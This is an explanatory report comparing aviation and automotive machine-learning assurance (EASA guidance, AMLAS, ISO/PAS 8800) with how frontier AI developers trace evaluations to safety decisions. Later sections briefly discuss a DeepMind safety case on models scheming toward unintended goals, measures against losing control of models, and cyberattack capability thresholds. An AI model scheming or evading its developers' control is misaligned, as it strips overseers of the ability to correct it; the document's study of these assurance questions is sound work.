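According to the final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), more than fifteen factors influence completeness and representativeness, and no method the project tested could isolate even a subset of them. The methods were useful for tables and images, but experts still had to interpret the results. Tests on numerical representations of speech "did not yield helpful results". This is discouraging for evaluation suites because, of the three kinds of data, only speech consisted of language.

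### How much data is enough?

None of the objectives sets a minimum number of samples. The amount of data matters mainly through LM-04, which asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and in use. EASA gives this example, where n is the number of training samples:

gap < √((d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n)

The bound may fail with probability δ. The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of samples that models of this type could label in every possible way. A more flexible model needs more data because it can fit its training samples by chance.

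If d is 10,000, δ is 0.001 and the team has a million training images, the bound is about 0.23. A detector with a 2% error rate in training might then have an error rate of up to 25% in use, so the bound is useless as a guarantee. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion images. Large neural networks usually have a VC dimension far above 10,000, so they would need even more. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for such models without an unreasonable amount of training data.

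EASA also allows applicants to calculate a bound from the verification data that does not depend on how complex the model is. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 independent images are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, again with a 0.001 chance of being wrong. A camera can record 38,000 frames in 21 minutes, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the video contains far fewer independent images.

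The calculation also assumes that the images are representative and that nobody used them to choose the model. If either assumption is false, even a large sample only gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If both are true, the bound still applies only to the average over the whole ODD, so a detector could satisfy it and fail on all five images that combine fog, darkness and a half-hidden sign.

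### Stricter demands for more critical systems

Aviation engineers give each part of a system an assurance level that reflects how bad its failure could be. For aircraft, development assurance levels (DALs) run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through D, where its effects would be minor, to E, where it would not affect safety. Software for air-traffic services has a similar scale.

For each level, EASA specifies whether the applicant should satisfy an objective with independence, should satisfy it, or may choose to. In aviation assurance, "with independence" means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it. How strict the data requirements are can also depend on how critical the component is. EASA expects the verification data for a critical component to be strictly independent, but for a less critical one it may accept a certain proportion of data that also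 appear in the training or validation set.

Applicants cannot yet use the top of this scale. EASA will initially accept components that learn from labelled examples up to DAL C, and those that learn from unlabelled data only at DAL D, because experience is still limited and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. Issue 2 describes what EASA would expect of a component whose failure could be catastrophic, but EASA is not prepared to approve one on that basis. Applying these objectives to a frontier model with catastrophic risks would therefore go beyond the limit EASA has set for itself.

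A team that can't fully meet the learning objectives can compensate with other safety measures, such as monitoring the component's output and switching to a conventional backup when something looks wrong. EASA does not allow such measures to make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

### From guidance to rules

NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step from this guidance towards binding rules. It contains the detailed specifications, guidance material and acceptable means of compliance (each one way of meeting a rule that the regulator has agreed to in advance), according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described the notice as the first of two stages and reported that the consultation would last three months.

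EASA's terms of reference for the project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 2 the starting point, so the data objectives in Issue 2 are a good guide to the subjects the rules will cover, but not to their wording. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, regulatory specialists at the training company CAE describe the proposed requirements as high-level and technology-neutral. If they stay that way, much of the detail about data will have to come from guidance and industry standards. EASA's proposed third issue of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, systems built on explicit rules and symbols, and more autonomous systems.

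The main industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on it jointly since 2019. In August 2025, they were still dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. By October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, the EUROCAE working group's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting document is due six months later.

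The draft applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Like EASA's guidance, it covers aircraft components up to DAL C, but it goes one level higher than EASA for air-traffic software. The 2025 presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is hard to reconcile with the York researchers' view that safety and performance are different claims, unless the thresholds come from a hazard analysis.

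### How ISO/PAS 8800 connects a gap in the data to an accident

ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800 and publishes only a preview with the contents list for free. Clause 11 covers data. Hawkins (2025) restates requirements from the clause and applies the specification to a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues use the same detector with the same numbered requirements.

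Clause 11 requires a team to define a dataset lifecycle, which is a plan for how it will gather, create, analyse, verify, validate, manage and maintain its data sets. The plan must allow for changes to the safety requirements and for problems that appear once cars are on the road, so the team may need to update its data sets for as long as the cars are in use.

The most distinctive part of the clause is dataset safety analysis. Engineers look for possible insufficiencies in a dataset, find their root causes and ask whether each insufficiency could lead the AI system to violate a safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements that specify how to prevent or mitigate the dangerous ones. They must also be able to trace every dataset requirement to a safety requirement.

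In the BSI example, the team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. Hawkins doesn't spell out the analysis in between, but it might go like this:

1. Insufficiency: the data set contains too few images with heavy rain.
2. Root cause: the drivers who collected the images usually stayed at home in bad weather.
3. Effect on the model: the detector misses many signs in heavy rain, so it violates the robustness requirement (MLR2).
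4. Effect on the car: the detector finds the sign in fewer than 95% of frames, which violates SR1, and the car may enter a junction at speed.
5. Countermeasure: the team collects images on rainy days, adds synthetic rain or restricts the car to lighter rain.

This gives engineers a way to justify a data requirement on safety grounds, which Paterson and colleagues had listed as an open problem for AMLAS's four properties. It can also show that a requirement is badly chosen. For example, DR4 requires equal numbers of images of every road sign. A stop-sign detector needs images of other signs so that it doesn't mistake them for stop signs and violate SR2. The team should therefore collect many images of signs that resemble stop signs, but has little reason to require equal numbers of the rest. The analysis does not determine how many images the team needs.

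The BSI example also shows that even a large dataset can be too small to cover every combination of class and conditions. The team starts with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. If each image showed one sign and covered a different combination, the images would cover at most 70% of the 74,304 combinations. DR5 exempts combinations that are not viable, but the team also discards some images to meet DR2 and DR4.

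The team fills gaps in the development data with a mathematical model of fog, and uses generative AI for glare and rain. It checks a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. The testers also use synthetic images where they cannot get real ones for the verification set. If they used the same fog model as the developers, the detector could learn to handle simulated fog and pass verification, even if real fog looks different. The two sets would then share a source of error despite having no images in common. To reduce this risk, EASA asks for verification data that ideally come from the real world, with synthetic data as a supplement.

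Separate rules for verification complement Clause 11. Every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, much as a test item in an evaluation suite needs a grading rule. Engineers must derive the cases using an appropriate mix of established methods, such as grouping inputs that should produce the same behaviour, testing values at the boundaries of a range, or using experience to guess where errors will occur. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some of its inputs, they must report this to the developers of the rest of the vehicle.

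### Where the three documents agree

EASA, AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 all tie the data to a declared environment and a stated purpose, and keep some data separate for verification. The agreement between AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ISO/PAS 8800 column of the table relies on an example by Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS. His example uses the four AMLAS properties, whereas the restated ISO/PAS 8800 clause requires each team to identify which properties of its data matter for safety.

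The biggest differences concern independence and traceability. AMLAS and the BSI example separate the people who prepare verification data from those who develop the model, while EASA's rule is about whether the data sets share data points. On traceability, EASA asks for a reproducible path from each data set back to its source. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on the link from a dataset requirement to the safety requirement it serves, and a complete record would need both the path and the link.

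| Property | AMLAS | EASA, Issue 2 | ISO/PAS 8800, with details from Hawkins | Which asks for more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Data match the system and its environment | Data support the intended use and suit the period of use | Images represent the car's environment, its camera and the camera's position | EASA, through timeliness |
| Completeness | Data cover the ways the environment varies, and the team justifies gaps | Each set covers the ODD, and tests cover all pairs of its parameters | The team analyses whether gaps could violate a safety requirement | EASA on coverage, ISO/PAS 8800 on the consequences of gaps |
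| Accuracy | Samples and labels are correct | Labels meet written requirements, and the data have suitable resolution and no corruption | Trained staff label the images, and the team checks a random sample | EASA |
| Balance | Samples have the required spread over classes or features | Data follow the right distribution, without unwanted bias | Development data have equal numbers per class, but verification data need not | AMLAS, which makes balance a separate property |
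| Independence | Developers do not see the verification data, and separation grows with criticality | Verification data share no data point with the other sets, with some relaxation at low criticality | People outside development create the verification data | AMLAS |
| Traceability | Records link hazards, requirements, data and results | The team can reproduce every step from the source data to the final sets | Each dataset requirement traces to a safety requirement | EASA on the origin of data, ISO/PAS 8800 on their purpose |

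## Where have these requirements been tried, and do their authors extend them to general-purpose models?

Researchers have used AMLAS to build safety cases for an emergency brake, a treatment adviser for hospitals and a wildfire alarm. Others have worked with EASA's guidance on software that finds runways or keeps aircraft apart. These teams managed to follow the requirements, but none tested whether components that meet them fail less often than components that don't. The documents are cautious about general-purpose models. EASA, for example, appears willing to accept a language model only as part of a system with a narrow job.

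### Trials of AMLAS on roads, in hospitals and for wildfires

SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Markus Borg and colleagues wrote an AMLAS safety case for its machine-learning component and tested the system in a simulator. According to Paterson and colleagues, Borg's team stressed the importance of safety requirements and operating context, and of repeating the stages as the work went on. Some data requirements are much easier to meet in a simulator, because each pedestrian's position is already known, so the labels are correct, and the team can generate any combination of conditions it wants. SMIRK is therefore weak evidence that a team could meet the same requirements with photographs of real streets.

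The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is outside AMLAS's main scope. Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to it and had the most trouble with the first two stages, which come before the work on data. Sepsis is complex and uncertain, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment and how the model's advice could lead to it. They then turned the hazard into specific requirements and constraints, some of which applied to the model's training.

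Hawkins and colleagues applied AMLAS in full to a wildfire alert system. They organised the safety case around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and explained how they controlled both at each stage. A more sensitive detector misses fewer fires but usually raises more false alarms. Developers of frontier models face a similar trade-off with safeguards that must block dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

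A fourth case, an AI system already in clinical use that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, may be the most instructive. Problems that emerged after deployment led the team to reopen its hazard analysis. One new hazard was that the system could correctly detect cancer in a tissue sample but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A test that scored only the diagnosis would count this as a success. The team discovered the hazard only through experience with the system in use, so it had no reason to write a data requirement about it at the design stage.

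The wildfire study was partly a test of its authors' own method. Paterson and colleagues give more weight to independent studies and single out the SMIRK study as impartial evidence of the method's benefits and limitations.

### An aircraft system with every answer checked

One aviation project went much further than sampling. Collision-avoidance systems tell pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X, a new generation of these systems, relies on a table that engineers compute in advance. For each possible encounter, the table lists a score for every available instruction, and the system issues the one with the highest score. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version for horizontal turns exceeds two gigabytes, but a recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

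Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space. A network makes mistakes, though, and a wrong instruction could turn a pilot towards the other aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied a remedy that works as follows:

1. Engineers train a small network to reproduce the table.
2. They run the network on every entry and compare its answers with the table.
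3. They store the correct answer for each entry that the network got wrong.
4. In flight, the system looks among the stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

The best designs had three to five hidden layers and reproduced at least 97% of the entries. For a table of a million entries, that would leave at most 30,000 corrections to store. The combined system gave the right answer for every entry and was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

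Several data requirements are trivial to meet here. The test data are complete because the engineers test every entry in the table. They can also test the network on the entries it trained on, because there are no others on which it could do worse. However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real encounters can fall between them. The researchers also used simplified, open-source versions of the system, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

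The method requires a complete list of inputs with the right answer to each. Nobody has such a list for a road-sign detector, let alone a frontier model, so testers have to rely on a sample. Christensen and colleagues observe that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space, and that mathematical proof is not yet a general substitute for testing. One early tool proved ten safety properties of collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it required grew exponentially with network size.

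### What remains unsettled in aviation

Software that finds runways in camera images is a more typical case. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) limited the ODD to clear daylight, no bad weather, and a single runway with distinctive markings in the expected position. The researchers removed training images taken outside these conditions. They did not split the rest at random, because images of the same runway are so similar that information would leak from the training set into the validation set. Keeping all the images from one flight together would not have solved this, since two flights can approach the same runway. To separate data properly, a team has to know what makes two samples alike, which EASA's rule against shared data points doesn't specify.

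Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have reconciled machine learning with conventional aviation assurance up to DAL C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. At higher levels, standard verification methods are not enough. They also cite a review that found no single method sufficient at every level.

Some of the difficulty is procedural, because aviation projects traditionally move through fixed phases and produce documents for approval at each one, whereas machine-learning developers go back and forth between data, training and tests. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that there are still technical and procedural barriers to using machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems. They add that American and European regulators are developing complementary policies that currently differ.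 A manufacturer selling in both markets may therefore need two sets of evidence for the same component.

### Does meeting the data requirements prevent failures?

Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" for AMLAS. They are running more case studies, which they expect to give qualitative insights into whether teams can follow the method and produce a clear safety case with it. A clear safety case is useful to an auditor but does not by itself show that a system has a low accident rate.

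The sepsis project came closest to measuring an effect. Festor and colleagues changed the model's training rewards to reflect their safety constraints, and the retrained model gave less hazardous advice when they tested it on old patient records. This result is encouraging for safety analysis as a whole, but it isn't evidence for the data requirements, because the improvement came from the changed rewards.

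The evidence is better for individual requirements. In the eye-disease study, for example, more careful labels reduced a model's errors. Researchers could run similar experiments on the other properties by training one model on data that meet a requirement and another on data that don't, then testing both in the same conditions.

Testing the full set of requirements would be much harder. Suppose one company follows AMLAS and its detector misses one stop sign in 2,000, while another company ignores AMLAS and its detector misses one in 1,000. Testing each detector on about 47,000 signs would usually be enough to show that the first is better, but not that AMLAS made the difference, because the first company may have had better engineers. To show that AMLAS helped, researchers would need many teams, preferably randomly assigned to use it or not, and the relevant sample size would be the number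 of teams.

Service records may eventually help, since EASA's proposed rules would require organisations to monitor their AI systems in operation, but these records will take a long time to build up. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems at its Level 2, where AI acts automatically under human oversight, or Level 3A, where it has more authority but a human can still override it. A frontier model that works for hours as an agent resembles these systems more than Level 1 systems, which only assist a person.

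So the case for the data requirements rests mainly on engineering reasoning. That reasoning is often strong even without a randomised trial, as when it predicts that a detector tested only in sunshine may fail in fog. It is weaker for requirements less obviously connected to failure, such as equal numbers of every road sign, and developers of frontier models have little reason to copy those without a separate argument.

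### Which models the documents cover

Paterson and colleagues say further work is needed to extend AMLAS to reinforcement learning, learning without labels, and newer techniques such as graph neural networks and neurosymbolic reasoning, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. Their list of future work does not include large language models.

Yet the University of York also presents AMLAS as part of a suite of guidance that extends to frontier AI through the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument, which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues published in 2025. The BIG Argument is a template for the safety case of a whole AI system, whether the AI in it is narrow or general-purpose, with a particular focus on new hazardous behaviour in frontier models and their use in open settings. It keeps three long-standing principles of safety engineering: safety depends on context, claims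 should be traceable, and effort should be proportionate to risk.

These two positions are compatible because AMLAS was always meant to supply one part of a larger safety case. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must combine it with guidance on the wider system. The BIG Argument extends that larger safety case to frontier models, but this does not show that the AMLAS data requirements, written with detectors and classifiers in mind, work unchanged for the frontier model itself.

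ISO/PAS 8800 defines its scope by product, the road vehicle, rather than by technique. It would therefore cover a language model that helped decide when a car should brake, but not the same model answering questions on a website, even if its answers were dangerous.

### EASA's conditions for language models

EASA's proposed third issue of its concept paper goes furthest towards language models. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a June 2026 essay on the issue's opening chapters, describes the scope as artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. General intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Language models are in scope, and the essay reports that EASA would allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance, but it does not name the assurance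 levels. Issue 2 went no higher than DAL C for any learned component, so a higher limit for language models would be surprising.

The conditions could still change. EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August 2026, and on 5 December its consultation page still listed the document as a proposed issue. The draft rules in NPA 2025-07 are also unfinished. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Those draft rules stop at Level 2 and cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

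At an EASA conference, the Lufthansa Group described a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model that it is investigating with EASA under an innovation partnership. In a paper for aviation directors, EASA also proposed a rule for AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification (formal approval for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

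If a mechanic asks such an assistant why a hydraulic pump has failed, then confirms the suggested fault with the tests in the manufacturer's manual, the assistant might need no qualification under EASA's rule. That no longer holds if the mechanic replaces the part based on the assistant's answer alone. The model is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot decide how much evidence it needs without knowing how people will use its answers.

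The assistant also has a describable operating domain, made up of certain aircraft, certain manuals and the questions mechanics ask. A company could write data requirements for it almost as it would for a runway detector. That doesn't help much with an evaluation suite that a frontier developer uses to decide whether to release a model to millions of people for whatever purposes they choose.

### The argument for applying the requirements

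Some safety engineers regard this lack of a declared purpose as a fault that developers should correct. In 2023 Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems, proposed using operational design domains in risk assessments of general-purpose AI. Hazards depend on the setting, so without a defined setting an assessor cannot list them or say which errors matter. A wrong drug dose, for example, is dangerous in a tool for nurses but harmless in a short story. On this view, the requirement still applies to general-purpose models, and developers aren't entitled to claim that a model is safe unless they can say where it is meant to work.

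The argument is persuasive for mistakes in ordinary use but less so for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack will not stay within the declared domain. A developer could exclude cyberattacks from the permitted uses, but would still have to show that its safeguards enforce the exclusion.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes applying aviation's requirements to the written instructions that govern an AI system, such as a company's system prompt, instead of to the model. The paper argues that traceability breaks down for AI systems because their behaviour is not deterministic. The instructions, however, are fixed texts, so a reviewer can check whether they state what counts as success, how someone will verify it and when the instructions expire.

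Randomness is not the main obstacle, however, because engineers can't trace a road-sign detector's output to a requirement even when it gives the same output every time for the same image. A complete system prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Zietsman is promoting his own checklist, PromptQ, and his finding that 37% of AI governance documents fall below a quality threshold comes from a companion paper to the same project.

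His most useful borrowing is from DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools. If a tool changes, its developer must analyse the effects and requalify whatever the change has put in doubt. If only the environment changes, the tool's approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent.

The same rule would be useful for evaluation results. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in March and gives it new programming tools in May. The March result would no longer support a safety claim until the developer repeated the test or showed that the tools made no relevant difference. This rule meets all three conditions for carrying over: it is easy to state, an auditor with access to the records could check it, and ignoring it could leave a dangerous ability undetected.

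### The argument for caution

In their 2025 paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent much of their careers on the assurance of critical systems, want AI developers to learn from older industries. They worry that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and don't explain which risks are tolerable. They also think current methods lack the theories needed to assure a model's behaviour. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and in their view everyday techniques cannot simply be scaled up to provide it.

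Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of flight. No manufacturer can demonstrate that by testing alone. Engineers get most of their confidence from knowing how the system works, from backups that fail independently and from long experience with similar designs. A frontier developer that copied only the rules about test data would lack much of what makes test results convincing in aviation.

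The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raises a related objection. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also warned that an AI system may respond to a situation outside its ODD with a made-up solution, without showing the user that anything is wrong. EASA's approach relies on detecting when a component leaves its declared conditions, so that another system or a person can take over. A camera system can monitor brightness or blur, but it is much less clear what to measure when a mechanic asks a language model a slightly unusual question.

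Neither Khlaaf nor Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a good test score as sufficient evidence by itself. Khlaaf proposes that developers declare a use and derive the tests from it, which they can do now. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection still applies after developers have done this, and it grows stronger as the possible harm increases. Fairly ordinary evidence could be enough for a maintenance assistant if a mechanic checks every suggestion it makes. Data of the same quality would support a much weaker conclusion about a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and EASA's limits on criticality would rule out a comparable system in an aircraft.

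## Can a frontier evaluation be traced to a safety requirement?

Nobody can judge whether test data are relevant or complete without knowing what they are supposed to show. A suite of 500 hacking tasks might be enough to show that a model can't break into a small shop's website, yet reveal little about whether it could shut down a hospital. Traceability therefore comes before the other data requirements. A full chain has six parts, and for the hospital it might look like this:

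1. Hazard: a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers.
2. Safety requirement: the model must be unable to break into a network defended as well as a typical hospital's.
3. Data requirement: the suite must include practice networks with every defence that hospitals commonly use.
4. Test item: one practice network asks for a code from the user's phone at login, and the model succeeds if it reads a marked file.
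5. Result: the model fails on all 40 networks, with ten attempts at each.
6. Decision: the company releases the model without extra protection against hacking.

An auditor could follow this chain down from the hazards to look for any that no item tests, or up from the items to look for any that serve no requirement. Aviation engineers check conventional code in the same way, but for neural networks EASA has them tie the data to the ODD instead.

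### A recorded chain for a car

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works out the upper part of such a chain for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. A model finds the lane markings in camera images, and other software uses the markings to steer.

The top requirement is that the car stay within a safe area, with a failure probability below 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour. The researchers use this to derive a limit on the error in the car's estimate of its own position, which must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. They then derive requirements for the model, including a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. A table links each requirement to the one above it and to a numbered justification.

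With this record, a reader can find the weak points. The researchers assume that errors tend to persist from one frame to the next and calculate that the model's accuracy must be at least 0.973. They settle on 0.889, citing other protections in the car and the results of validation, but they show no calculation for the change. The lower requirement allows the model to be wrong in up to 11.1% of frames instead of 2.7%.

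The units also seem to be wrong. The researchers limit the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to 0.66 metres, but a squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the position requirement allows.

Even a carefully built chain from safety requirement to evaluation contains expert judgement and mistakes, but writing it down lets other people see where they are.

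### From harm to decision at three companies

Frontier developers publish parts of such a chain in safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company plans to strengthen its protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that automate research. The stated harm is that very fast progress in fields such as weapons development or AI itself could threaten international security. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has become twice as fast (two years of progress in one), plausibly because of automation. If developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently),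 doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

This threshold is more exact than most, but no set of test items can measure it directly, because the speed of AI progress isn't a property of one model. Anthropic also has to judge how much of any increase in speed is due to automation. It acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

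Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to take measures such as logging all critical AI development work and publishing reports that an outside expert reviews. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them on its own. Its actions therefore depend partly on what its competitors do, which testing the model can't determine.

OpenAI's threshold for cybersecurity has a clearer link to decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's definition of severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can discover unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help.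 It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

That definition sets no number for "many", which could mean five systems or fifty, so experts at OpenAI had to judge whether the results of its Astra model met it. In August 2026, after internal evaluations, they decided they could not rule out that the model had reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this was enough for the company to expand its testing, slow the model's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Requiring action when a capability can't be ruled out suits an inability claim, because a company that can't prove the claim has to act as if it were false.

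On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited access to the most powerful cyber tools.

A reader can trace OpenAI's decisions back to its judgement, but it is harder to trace the judgement back to scores. The definition also requires the model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI announced that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which allows for occasional help. The company may have chosen plainer words for the public, but an auditor would still want to know which version the tests addressed.

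The auditor would also need to know which version of the rules and tests applied. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising its framework while still assessing Astra. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the model's system card saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, with results for the new versions in an appendix. Without such a note, readers might compare scores from two different tests.

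Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. It is based on "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. Stelling and colleagues report that DeepMind describes the levels of this ability as exploratory and sets no acceptable level of risk for them. DeepMind was still researching what to do about models at the highest level. Its researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by pursuing such goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

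| Link | Anthropic: automated research | OpenAI: cyberattacks | Google DeepMind: unintended goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated harm | Threats to international security from very fast progress | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Severe harm", not defined in the safety case |
| Threshold | Model replaces all research staff, or progress doubles in speed | Model attacks many hardened systems without human intervention | Levels of instrumental reasoning, described as exploratory |
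| Evaluations | Not specified in detail in advance | Grouped by threshold in system cards | Tests of two abilities in a published safety case |
| From scores to a judgement | Experts judge, partly from the speed of AI progress | Experts judge what counts as "many" | Researchers argue from test results to inability |
| From judgement to decision | Planned measures, with stricter ones depending on competitors | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Unclear whether the safety case affected deployment |

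Companies have a reason not to name their tests in advance, since they may later find better ones. An early version of Anthropic's policy specified placeholder tasks to test how well a model works on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had switched to better tasks, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal change first. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed to be more flexible.

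However, Anthropic could notice these departures only because the policy was specific. A company could keep both the flexibility to change a test and the ability to notice departures, provided that it recorded the old version, the new version and the reason for the change before it saw the model's results.

Companies can also act without waiting for a threshold. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. The company's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit. A pause needs less justification from test data than a release does, because the main danger of a faulty evaluation is that a company releases a model it should have held back.

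### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18% and the lowest score was 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%.

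Two of the criteria are close to traceability. Both concern the measures a company plans against losing control of a model:

- Evidence that the measures would meet their goals: OpenAI scored 50%, and the other 11 companies scored 10% or less. Even OpenAI earned its score by describing what the measures should achieve, without evidence that they would achieve it.
- The assumptions on which the measures depend: Google DeepMind scored 50% for recognising that such assumptions exist, though it did not list them for each measure. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

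Companies scored little better on thresholds, with eight getting 10% or less for expressing them in numbers. No company showed in advance that its planned protections would keep the risk acceptable once a model had crossed a threshold, although Google DeepMind got 50% for giving some of the reasoning.

These scores are based on published documents, so a company might score badly despite keeping a detailed chain in its internal files, or score well by promising a process that turns out to be useless. Anthropic's rating is also out of date because it covers version 2.2 of a policy that the company rewrote in February 2026.

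The new policy requires regular risk reports, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more explicit structure. Its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One of the eight is that Anthropic's analysis of how harm could occur is sufficient. In the AMLAS scoping pattern, the corresponding point is an assumption, so Anthropic has more to prove. But several claims give probabilities only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If one reader takes "somewhat unlikely" to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 40%, they may disagree about whether the claims together make the risk small enough.

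Regulation may lead companies to record more of the chain. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers defined in terms of a model's capabilities, and a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable. The tiers correspond to the threshold in the chain, and the justification corresponds to the decision.

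California, by contrast, can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This could perversely reward vagueness, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

### How one safety case linked tests to claims

Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the Google DeepMind safety case. The reviewers included Robin Bloomfield, co-author of *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed to both this review and the rating of frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

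The reviewers praised the safety case for stating its argument unusually explicitly, but they found gaps near the top of the chain. DeepMind's researchers had not defined severe harm or specified whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools. They also had not published a hazard analysis or any safety requirements derived from one. The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm, which included any incident with losses above $1 billion. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is over a hundred times higher, so whether the same evidence is adequate could depend on which definition is used.

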